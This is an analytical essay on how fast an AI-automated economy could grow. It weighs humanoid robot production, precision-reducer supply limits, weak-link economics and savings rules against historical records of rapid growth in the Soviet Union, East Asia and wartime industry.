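The number of industrial robots in use has grown faster than production, doubling in a little under seven years, because factories install about three times as many robots as they retire. If yearly installations and retirements stayed at their 2025 levels, the number in use would take 12 years to double again.

### Humanoid production in late 2026

Counts of humanoids differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports about 7,000 sales in 2025, but it covers only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres and draws on a sample of 238 suppliers without scaling the results up to the whole industry. The figure also excludes consumer and military humanoids, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms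 including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Chinese companies alone shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, roughly 80% of the world total. That implies about 18,000 worldwide, close to Epoch's estimate.

The Chinese company AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint puts this at 43.1% of the market, which implies 22,500 worldwide. That is an annual rate of 45,000, 2.5 times the roughly 18,000 shipped in 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so the doubling time is about seven months, close to Epoch's six-month trend. This estimate is rough because the two totals come from different counts. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 looks too high, since manufacturers would have to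 ship three times as many humanoids in the second half of the year as in the first.

Manufacturers often report total output to date or capacity rather than yearly production. AgiBot's 20,000th robot left the production line in September 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), but that total covers the company's whole history. The American company Figure reported that its capacity rose 24-fold in 120 days, from one robot a day to one an hour. But the industry site CNMRA reports expected output of about 55 robots a week, which is only eight to eleven times the old rate, depending on whether the plant used to work seven or five days a week.

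Nobody publishes a count of humanoids in working use. If production quadrupled every year up to 2025, manufacturers had made about 21,000 by the end of that year and about 44,000 by the middle of 2026. That is less than 1% of the number of industrial robots, and many of these humanoids do no productive work. The Federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies collecting data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing only a few, or at most a few dozen, in their plants. Chinese regulators have slowed stock market listings by humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

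### Precision reducers

If demand did take off, Denain and Rivière expect precision reducers to run short before any other part. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Without friction, a 100-to-1 reducer would cut a motor's speed from 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiply its torque by 100. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

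Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each part by the number in one robot. Their cheap to mid-range humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would cap production at 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. The last column of the table shows how much the supply of each part would have to grow to reach 10 million humanoids a year.

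| Part | Humanoids per year from today's supply | Growth in supply for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 each | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
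| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Most other parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The ceilings in the table could be too high or too low. They assume humanoid makers could buy the whole world supply, leaving none for industrial arms or quadrupeds, which biases them upward. But manufacturers publish little about their output of motors, screws and sensors, so the true supply of those parts is probably larger than the estimates.

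If robots had more capable hands, fewer could be built with today's supply of parts. Denain and Rivière put the latest version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, at about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand. If each actuator had its own strain wave reducer, a robot would need about 112 reducers instead of 12, and today's supply would be enough for only about 107,000 robots a year. They doubt that this would delay the first wave of robots much, because warehouses and light manufacturing don't require such hands and better software can make up for simple grippers. That is reasonable for early sales, but an industrial explosion requires robots that can do all manual work, including the delicate assembly of other robots, so it may depend on better hands.

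Reducer supply could still grow quickly. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept low profits, invest heavily and work close to the robot makers, so they can improve designs faster than the established Japanese companies. Denain and Rivière expect production to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, in line with current expansion plans. If demand jumps, they think production could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

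Growing that much in three years would mean doubling every 7 to 11 months. The main reasons to think this is possible are that the product is relatively simple and that Chinese companies expanded quickly in solar panels and batteries. It is plausible, but much less certain than the fourfold increase.

### Factory space and workers

Agility Robotics, an American company, has a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory where it aims to make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will achieve 60% of this, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres) of factory space, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

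The plant now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At its current output per square foot, making 10 million a year would take at least 1.4 billion square feet, about 13 times the earlier figure. The earlier figure is still believable, because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year and a car is much bigger than a humanoid.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 people, at 2,000 per site, and that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, a range based on battery and car plants. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its factory, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would mean almost 800,000 workers, but Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot.

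Even 800,000 workers would be a small share of the world's factory workforce. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. With 5.08 million robots in use, that implies about 330 million employees. Finding staff for final assembly would therefore not be the main difficulty. Building new plants would take longer, at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

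### Production by 2030

To estimate production in 2030, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid production would be about 200,000 a year. Recent shipments are consistent with that starting point. In the first half of 2026 they ran at a rate of 45,000 robots a year, which would grow to about 230,000 by the end of 2027 if production doubled every nine months. The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of the yearly production rate three years after the jump.

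| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

If humanoid production starts at 200,000 a year, reaching the clearly achievable range would mean doubling output every 9 to 12 months, and reaching the plausible range would mean doubling it every 6 to 8 months. Growth would be uneven because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. A separate calculation based on past demand shocks, including wartime ones, gives 10 to 30 million a year, but Denain and Rivière put more weight on the limits set by factories and reducers.

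Producing both humanoids and quadrupeds at the upper ends of their plausible ranges would be hard. Ten million humanoids, with six planetary reducers each, would need 60 million reducers a year, and 15 million quadrupeds, with four each, would need another 60 million. The total of 120 million is 40 times today's supply, above the 10 to 30 times that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. The lower ends, 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds, would need about 21 times today's supply.

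Todd expects converted car factories to make a billion robots a year, which is at least 100 times Epoch's plausible range, though over a longer period of up to five years. That output would require about 2,000 times today's supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers, so the supply would have to double every five and a half months for five years. Car factories have the floor space but not these parts. Elon Musk has said that almost all of Optimus's components are new and have no existing supply chain. The available evidence therefore favours millions of robots a year by 2030, not hundreds of millions, if people run the factories.

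### Comparison with a self-replicating economy

In Binder's model of an economy that has just become fully automated, the number of robots in use rises from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The model assumes that plants run around the clock and robot bodies cost $30,000 each. For comparison with Epoch's estimate, if humanoid production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million over three years, manufacturers would by then have built roughly 4 to 8 million robots. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to between 13 and 28 million, a range that includes Binder's 20 million. On the clearly achievable path, the total after four years would be only 4 to 8 million.

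So Binder's early robot numbers are at the optimistic end of what today's supply chains could support, but not far beyond it. His model of this transition has only 71 industries and groups reducers with other machinery, so it could not show a shortage of them. Epoch's estimate is no check on the later years, when most of Binder's growth occurs.

If one humanoid could replace one worker, then on Epoch's figures, factories making 10 million humanoids a year would produce enough to replace 120,000 people assembling robots in less than five days. Replacing 800,000 would take about a month. But because labour is not the main limit at this scale, replacing those workers would not speed up production much by itself. To do that, robots would need to build factories faster, or make more reducers and machine tools. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten their timelines in these ways after the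 first few waves of production.

The estimate gives little information about how fast the whole capital stock could double. At Todd's figure of 80 kilograms each, 10 million humanoids would weigh 800,000 tonnes, about 0.6% of the weight of the cars made each year. Manufacturers could reach that output without noticeably raising world steel or electricity production, both of which a self-replicating economy would have to double repeatedly.

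Denain and Rivière also don't include AI chips among the parts that could be bottlenecks for humanoids. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* had thought advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck, since doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult. On reflection, the reader thought chips were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but still wanted someone to analyse the problem.

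## The case that growth stays slow after automation

*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to yearly growth at best. One reason is that people may go on doing some tasks for decades, and those tasks could slow growth in the rest of the economy. Other reasons would apply even if machines could do all the work. People might consume most of what the machines made, run out of things to buy, or refuse to let the machines spread.

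### Weak links

Making almost anything takes many tasks, and the worst-performed task can limit the whole. Economists call such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Slow tasks limit output in a similar way. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert.

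The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. Use of the cheaper task then rises by a smaller percentage than its price falls, so its share of spending shrinks.

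Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks, and xᵢ is the amount of task i compared with today. In the usual formula, output compared with today is

Y = [average of xᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is 0.5, this is 10 divided by the sum of the 1/xᵢ terms. If machines do ten times as much of nine tasks while people do the same amount of the tenth, the sum is 9/10 + 1, or 1.9, and output rises 5.3-fold. Output can never rise more than tenfold, however good the machines get.

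| Increase in the nine automated tasks | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 2.6 times | 5.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 100 times | 2.7 times | 9.2 times | 63 times |
| No limit | 2.7 times | 10 times | No limit |

Evidence from computers suggests that σ is below 1. Computing has become much cheaper and businesses use far more of it, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour also cluster around 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. But this evidence comes from economies in which machines could not do the remaining tasks at a reasonable price. It can be used to estimate how much those tasks limit output while people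 do them, but not how long people will need to keep doing them.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how long that might be. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and assess which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the human share halves every 41 years.

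They combine these shares with official productivity data and estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because better machines would have helped with too few tasks. They then simulate a future in which part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and the improved machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

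In March, Jones and Tonetti replaced the numbers in their January 2026 draft. The trend in the table is what income per person would be if growth stayed constant.

| Draft | Assumption about AI | σ | Result for income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automation continues as in the past | 0.5 | 4% above trend in 2040, 19% in 2060 |
| March | Automation continues as in the past | 0.3 | 13% above trend in 2060 |
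| March | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | 0.3 | Growth of almost 10% a year by 2040 |

In a talk in May, Jones presented a newer version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Even at that rate, income would take more than five years to double.

These results depend heavily on a chatbot's judgements about which tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti called this the "weak link" of their own January results. If the true automation rate were half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The elasticity, σ, also matters. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 but by only 18% with σ at 0.3.

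In Jones and Tonetti's model, slow growth comes mainly from slow automation. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but it eventually falls to a very low rate if 3% of tasks always need people. If automation continues at its historical pace, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, because the last tasks are still a long way off. In the fast-automation case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

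The model's assumptions about investment and capital also slow growth, though they get less attention. The economy always invests 20% of its output, starts with $2.50 of capital per dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. In the one-capital formula, these numbers give growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, even if machines do all the work. Investing 60% would give 19% a year and a doubling time of 3.6 years. So these assumptions could produce slow growth even if full automation came tomorrow, at least until machines improved.

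Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He reads Jones and Tonetti's slow case as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, which would explain nearly all of the disagreement. The

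 point about elasticity is right, but the 2030 date is much less certain because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and carmakers are still testing humanoid robots in small numbers.

### Smaller forecasts and past technologies

The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu published a much lower forecast in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Binder, apparently describing the same analysis, puts the total gain at about 1% of US GDP over ten years and says the estimate rests on "essentially freezing 2023 capabilities". Binder is an opponent of the forecast, but if the description is accurate, that assumption is already out of date. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

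The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and got 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Neither number is a forecast of what would happen if machines could do all human work.

The historical record is a better reason to expect slow growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones suggests that these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same. The sceptic in *The Great Inflection*, a debate published in Asterisk, also argues that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. The record shows that a technology can change daily life without changing the growth rate. But none of those inventions could replace workers in general, so the number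 of workers still limited production.

Another argument is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply. This evidence weakens predictions that growth will keep accelerating, but it doesn't affect Binder's one-year doubling time, which assumes no new research.

### If people must do one task in 20

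Binder first replies that physical output can grow even if human services do not. A machine economy needs steel, machine tools and power stations, and it can double all of them without more babysitters or singers.

This reply is compatible with slow growth in GDP. Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on human services, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If the output of goods doubles every year for ten years while services stay the same, the economy makes about a thousand times as many goods, but total output, by the formula above, only doubles. This is because people value each extra good less compared with the scarce services. GDP would grow by an average of 7% a year, while the number of factories would grow by 100% a year.

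His second reply concerns tasks that factories do need. If 20 workers did 20 equally important tasks and machines took over 19 of them, all 20 workers could move to the last one. Every task could then expand 20-fold, so output could too, whatever the elasticity, before production needed more people. That increase is 4.3 doublings, which would take a little over four years if output doubled every year, or about seven if it doubled every 20 months. Binder expects that by then someone will probably have automated the last tasks.

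The argument depends on workers being able to move. If nobody could, the maximum gain under Jones and Tonetti's formula would be 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, and there would be no gain if producers needed every task in fixed proportions. If a fifth of the displaced workers could learn the remaining work, the share of the workforce doing it would rise from 5% to 24%, enough for output to grow nearly fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. AI instructions through a headset might speed up retraining, but there is little evidence on how much people can gain from such coaching.

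How far production can grow also depends on where the remaining human tasks are. Construction's share of output is about four times as large in Binder's fastest-growing mix as in today's economy. If all the tasks that still needed people were in construction, each dollar of output would require about four times as much human work as with today's mix. Production could then grow only about fivefold before workers ran short, even if everyone could become a builder.

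Shortages of rare skills could slow growth more than shortages of common ones. Suppose one worker in a thousand had a skill that took ten years to learn, and every chip factory depended on it. The skill would account for far less than one task in 20, but millions of displaced workers could not relieve a shortage of it until they had trained for ten years. The shortage would limit every industry that used chips, including robot making.

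Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades are less worrying: caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only wiring and perhaps negotiating are part of building factories, and engineers could design new factories for robots to wire. Binder's reply therefore works well against most of the usual examples, but it fails if even a small task is hard to automate, slow to learn and essential to making capital goods.

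### How much people would save

Growth after full automation would also depend on how much people reinvest. If they reinvested half, capital and the flow of consumer goods would both double every 20 months by Binder's estimate. They would double every 28 months at his lower growth rate of 0.59 at emergency utilisation, which allows for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates how much people would choose to save, using a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The rule weighs eating now against eating more later. In its standard form, the best growth rate is

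g = (r − ρ)/η.

Here r is the return on investment, which Binder sets equal to the maximum growth rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Investing a dollar brings a return of r, but people lose ρ by waiting and ηg because they will be richer when they spend the money. They should save until the return equals the sum of these two losses.

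Binder's growth rates are consistent with a discount rate of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With r at 0.59, growth is 0.32 a year, capital doubles in 2.2 years, and people reinvest about 54% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. If every plant runs every hour of the week, r is 0.95, growth is 0.57 a year, and capital doubles in 1.2 years.

Other plausible values change the result, but not enough to bring back today's growth rates. Binder reports that estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and that over 200 economists in one survey gave an average of 1.35. With the discount rate at 0.10 and r at 0.59, an η of 1 gives a doubling time of 17 months and an η of 2 gives 2.8 years. Fear of war or catastrophe would raise the discount rate, since people who might not live to enjoy their savings have less reason to save. At a discount rate of 0.30, the doubling time is 3.6 years. A ten-year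 doubling time would require a discount rate of about 0.49, which means valuing a benefit a year away at 61% of the same benefit today.

The rule describes what a single far-sighted planner would choose, and real people may save less. If they replaced worn-out equipment first and still consumed four-fifths of the remaining output, capital would take about six years to double. If they consumed four-fifths of all output and replaced equipment out of the rest, capital might not grow at all. High consumption is one of the few things that could keep growth slow in a fully automated economy, but people would have to pass up returns far higher than any available today.

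Binder expects competition to prevent this. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Companies would face the same pressure. But a country far ahead of its rivals could consume more without losing its lead, and rivals could agree to limit their build-up.

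### Who would buy the output

High reinvestment makes sense only if someone eventually wants what the factories make. In the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an edition of the first part of Binder's series, one reader asked, "Who is buying a car every other day?" and argued that an economy under human control can grow only as fast as people's wants.

Ordinary wants could support several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. Custom-built houses and round-the-clock personal care would add to that. It is harder to say who could pay. Another commenter worried that robots would lower wages while the boom raised interest rates and the prices of energy and materials. Poor people would then need a share of the profits or government transfers to buy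 what the factories could make. Binder's growth rates don't depend on whether poor people can pay, because in his calculation factories buy most of the output.

One reply to the first reader compared the situation to Factorio, a video game in which the player builds automated factories on an alien planet. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the local creatures want the products. That is physically correct, but it describes an economy that no longer serves people. A second reply was that an arms race or an ideological project could absorb any amount of output. The first reader answered that these were special scenarios and not the normal extension of today's economy.

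An arms race also wouldn't necessarily make capital double faster. Weapons count as consumption in a growth calculation because they don't produce anything. If armies took a quarter of the output left after replacing worn-out capital and households took another quarter, only half would remain for new capital, and the doubling time at emergency utilisation would again be 28 months. Military competition speeds up growth only while governments put factories ahead of weapons, which a country might do if it expected a war in several years but would not do if it expected one next month.

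### Regulation and slow adoption

People who want the output might still not allow the machines that make it, or might adopt them slowly. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known robot car race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work.

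Binder answers that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion. He considers a delay of a few years small, since nobody knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks. Businesses have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. That comparison is more convincing for software than for robots, which someone has to build, install and maintain.

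Regulation could slow growth as well as delay it. A five-year ban followed by unrestricted construction would delay growth by five years without changing the doubling time. A permit that added a year to every new factory would lengthen each round of growth, so capital would double more slowly for as long as the rule lasted. The effect of public resistance to automation would depend on the industry. Capital growth could slow a great deal if voters insisted on human builders, but a preference among parents for human babysitters would hardly affect it.

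Binder expects rules to slow deployment but thinks a complete stop would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and both would always be tempted to break it.

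This argument is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against delays of 10 or 20 years, because a permissive country would still need chips, robot parts and AI models from abroad. Governments have already restricted such exports. Binder himself mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, days after its release.

### Possibility and likelihood

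These objections are relevant to Grilo's point that Binder's analyses give little evidence about how likely an industrial explosion is. Growth models have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which supports the case for explosive growth, calls the argument from such models "strong but not unfaltering evidence", because bottlenecks other than labour may also shape today's growth rates.

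Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This is largely true of the weak-links argument, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over every task. But saving, demand or regulation could slow growth even if machines could do everything.

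A forecaster has to put a probability on each of these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the following has a 70% chance if the ones before it hold: AI can do all cognitive work by some date, robots can then do the physical work, people reinvest at least half of output, and governments allow it. The chance of all four would be 24%. If each had a 90% chance instead, it would be 66%.

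## The fastest growth on record

The fastest-growing national capital stocks have doubled in six to eight years, while yearly production of some single products has doubled in under six months. These records show how far each estimate exceeds the fastest growth observed, but they cannot establish how fast a fully automated economy would grow, because no economy has run without human workers.

### Countries and their capital stocks

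World output once took centuries to double and has recently doubled every 20 to 25 years, according to Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Some countries have grown much faster while catching up with richer ones. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* puts peak East Asian growth in the 20th century at about 12% a year, which would double output in six years.

The table shows growth that lasted a decade or more, plus the American war boom. The South Korean and Taiwanese rates come from *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994), and the Soviet rates from *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001). The Chinese and American figures are rounded official statistics.

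| Country and period | Quantity | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–40 | Total output | 12 years |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | GDP | 8.2 years |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | GDP | 8.1 years |
| Soviet Union, 1928–40 | Capital stock | 8.0 years |
| Soviet Union, 1950–60 | Capital stock | 7.6 years |
| China, 1980–2010 | GDP | About 7 years |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | Output outside farming | 6.7 years |
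| China, 2000–10 | Electricity generation | 6.1 years |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | Manufacturing output | 4.9 years |
| China, 2000–10 | Steel production | 4.3 years |
| United States, 1940–43 | GDP | 4.2 years |

The American boom was too short for output to double, and it is poor evidence of how fast capital can grow. About one in seven American workers was unemployed in 1940, and much of the growth came from idle people and plants going back to work.

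The Soviet rows are the best direct evidence on capital stocks. Allen also reports that capital outside farming rose from 136 billion roubles in 1928 to 345 billion in 1939 at constant prices, a doubling time of 8.2 years. The Soviet Union built up its own machinery industry, and Allen concludes that it did not need to import machines to grow quickly. Its capital stock therefore came closer to reproducing itself than that of a country that imports its machines.

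South Korea's capital may have grown even faster. Its non-farm output grew 10.4% a year and its non-farm workforce 5.4%. Young finds that better education added a further 1% or so a year to labour input growth. If capital earned a third of income and efficiency improved by 2% a year, capital must have grown about 12% a year to account for the rest of the output growth, doubling in 5.6 years. If efficiency improved by 3% a year, capital would have doubled in 7.4 years.

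### Electricity and steel in China

*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats energy production as probably the best single measure of an economy's physical size, because everything else needs energy. Between 2000 and 2010, China's electricity generation roughly tripled, from about 1,360 to 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, and its steel production rose fivefold, from about 130 million to 640 million tonnes a year.

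China is a useful check on Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy because it had many workers moving out of farming and invested roughly 40% of its GDP. In the model, electricity generation first doubles in 4.3 years if the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, or in 6.7 years with 30% saved and a one-year lag. China's doubling time of 6.1 years falls between the two, so the model's first doubling requires little beyond what China achieved.

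Binder's model departs from experience at the second doubling. At a 50% savings rate, electricity generation doubles again in 2.3 years, because by then the economy has far more capacity to make machines and metals. China's generation took about 11 years to double again after 2010. The model's faster doubling depends on robots replacing scarce workers and on the economy continuing to favour heavy industry, neither of which happened in China.

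### Smartphones, electric cars and wartime goods

Forethought gives no data to support its two-year doubling time for smartphones and electric cars, but sales figures roughly agree with it. Yearly smartphone sales rose from about 140 million in 2008 to nearly a billion in 2013, doubling every 1.8 years. Electric car sales rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 17 million in 2024, doubling every 1.6 years.

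War has produced faster growth. Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden rise in demand forced manufacturers to expand production of complex goods. They report the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after the shock. The table converts these factors into doubling times.

| Product | Growth per year before | Doubling time before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
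|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 times | No growth | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 9 months | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 3.1 years | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 2.5 years | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 times | No growth | 1.7 times | 16 months |
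| Drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 6.6 years | 1.32 times | 2.5 years |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks raise the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Applying that range to robots, they get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established types such as robotic arms and drones.

That range matches the fighter planes and both kinds of tank, but not the drones, whose multiplier rose by a factor of only 1.2. The drone figure may also cover a wider category than its label suggests. Denain and Rivière label it as first-person-view drones, small craft that pilots steer through a camera, but they also say that production of these drones went from artisan workshops to more than two million a year. Growth of 32% a year seems too slow for that.

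The two fastest cases started from little or nothing. The synthetic rubber industry grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, but it took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency. Fast growth from such a small base is a poor guide to later growth, as with humanoid robots today.

### Where the extra capacity came from

The wartime factories drew on an economy that already existed. American car makers stopped making civilian cars and converted their plants to make military vehicles. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months, much less time than building a new factory in the West. The government could also order whole industries to change what they made, and many of the workers had been unemployed. When wartime demand ended, production of military goods fell sharply.

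Peacetime products grew in a similar way, by replacing existing ones. Electric cars were largely made in place of petrol cars, and the total number of vehicles made in 2024 was close to its 2019 level. Smartphones replaced simpler phones, so total phone sales rose by only about half while smartphone sales rose sevenfold.

A single product can outgrow the rest of industry only for a limited time. If a product used a thousandth of a country's industrial capacity and its production doubled every six months, it would need all of that capacity after ten doublings, or five years. From then on, it could grow only as fast as industry as a whole. During the Second World War, US tank production grew more than fourfold a year, but total US output rose by only about two-thirds between 1940 and 1943.

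A small country can also grow quickly by using machinery built elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Guyana's output grew roughly fivefold between 2019 and 2024, doubling about every two years, after foreign companies began pumping its offshore oil from production ships built abroad.

Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's 2021 report lists the objection that no part of the economy shows any evidence of explosive growth. Parts of the economy have grown much faster than 30% a year, sometimes for several years. But they did so by drawing on the rest of the economy, so these cases don't show that the whole economy could grow that fast.

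### Whether labour held back earlier booms

Binder attributes slow growth in the past to a shortage of workers and high consumption, and Epoch AI also treats labour as the main limit. If they are right, capital should have grown fastest where workers were plentiful and investment was high, and investment should have added less to output once the spare workers ran out.

The Soviet Union fits the first prediction. In 1928 it had little capital and a large rural population without enough useful work. The government raised investment from 8% of output to over 20% by the mid-1930s. It also directed more of the country's new machinery and construction to the industries that made machinery and steel. Allen used simulations to estimate how much each policy contributed. One of his variables is the share of capital goods used to make more capital goods. The doubling times below follow from his figures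 for non-farm capital.

| Simulated policy | Share of capital goods reinvested in making capital goods | Capital in 1939, billion roubles | Doubling time, 1928–39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hire only workers who pay for themselves | 7% | 163 | 43 years |
| The same | 23% | 259 | 12 years |
| Firms have output targets and easy credit, so everyone has a job | 23% | 318 | 9.0 years |
| The same, with collective farms | 23% | 344 | 8.2 years |

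Most of the acceleration came from using machines to make more machines, and some came from putting idle people to work. Binder's calculation relies on the same mechanism at a much larger scale. Collective farming, which Stalin imposed by force and which contributed to a famine that killed millions, added little to growth in the simulations. Allen also estimates that consumption per person rose by a quarter during the 1930s, so investment did not grow only at the expense of living standards.

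The Soviet figures also allow a rough estimate of growth with full reinvestment. If investing 20% of output made capital grow 9% a year, investing all of it would have doubled capital in 1.1 years if 5% wore out each year, or 1.6 years if none did. In Allen's simulations with full employment and collective farms, each extra percentage point of capital goods reinvested raises growth by about 0.3 points. Extending that trend from 23% to 100% reinvestment gives a longer doubling time of 2.2 years.

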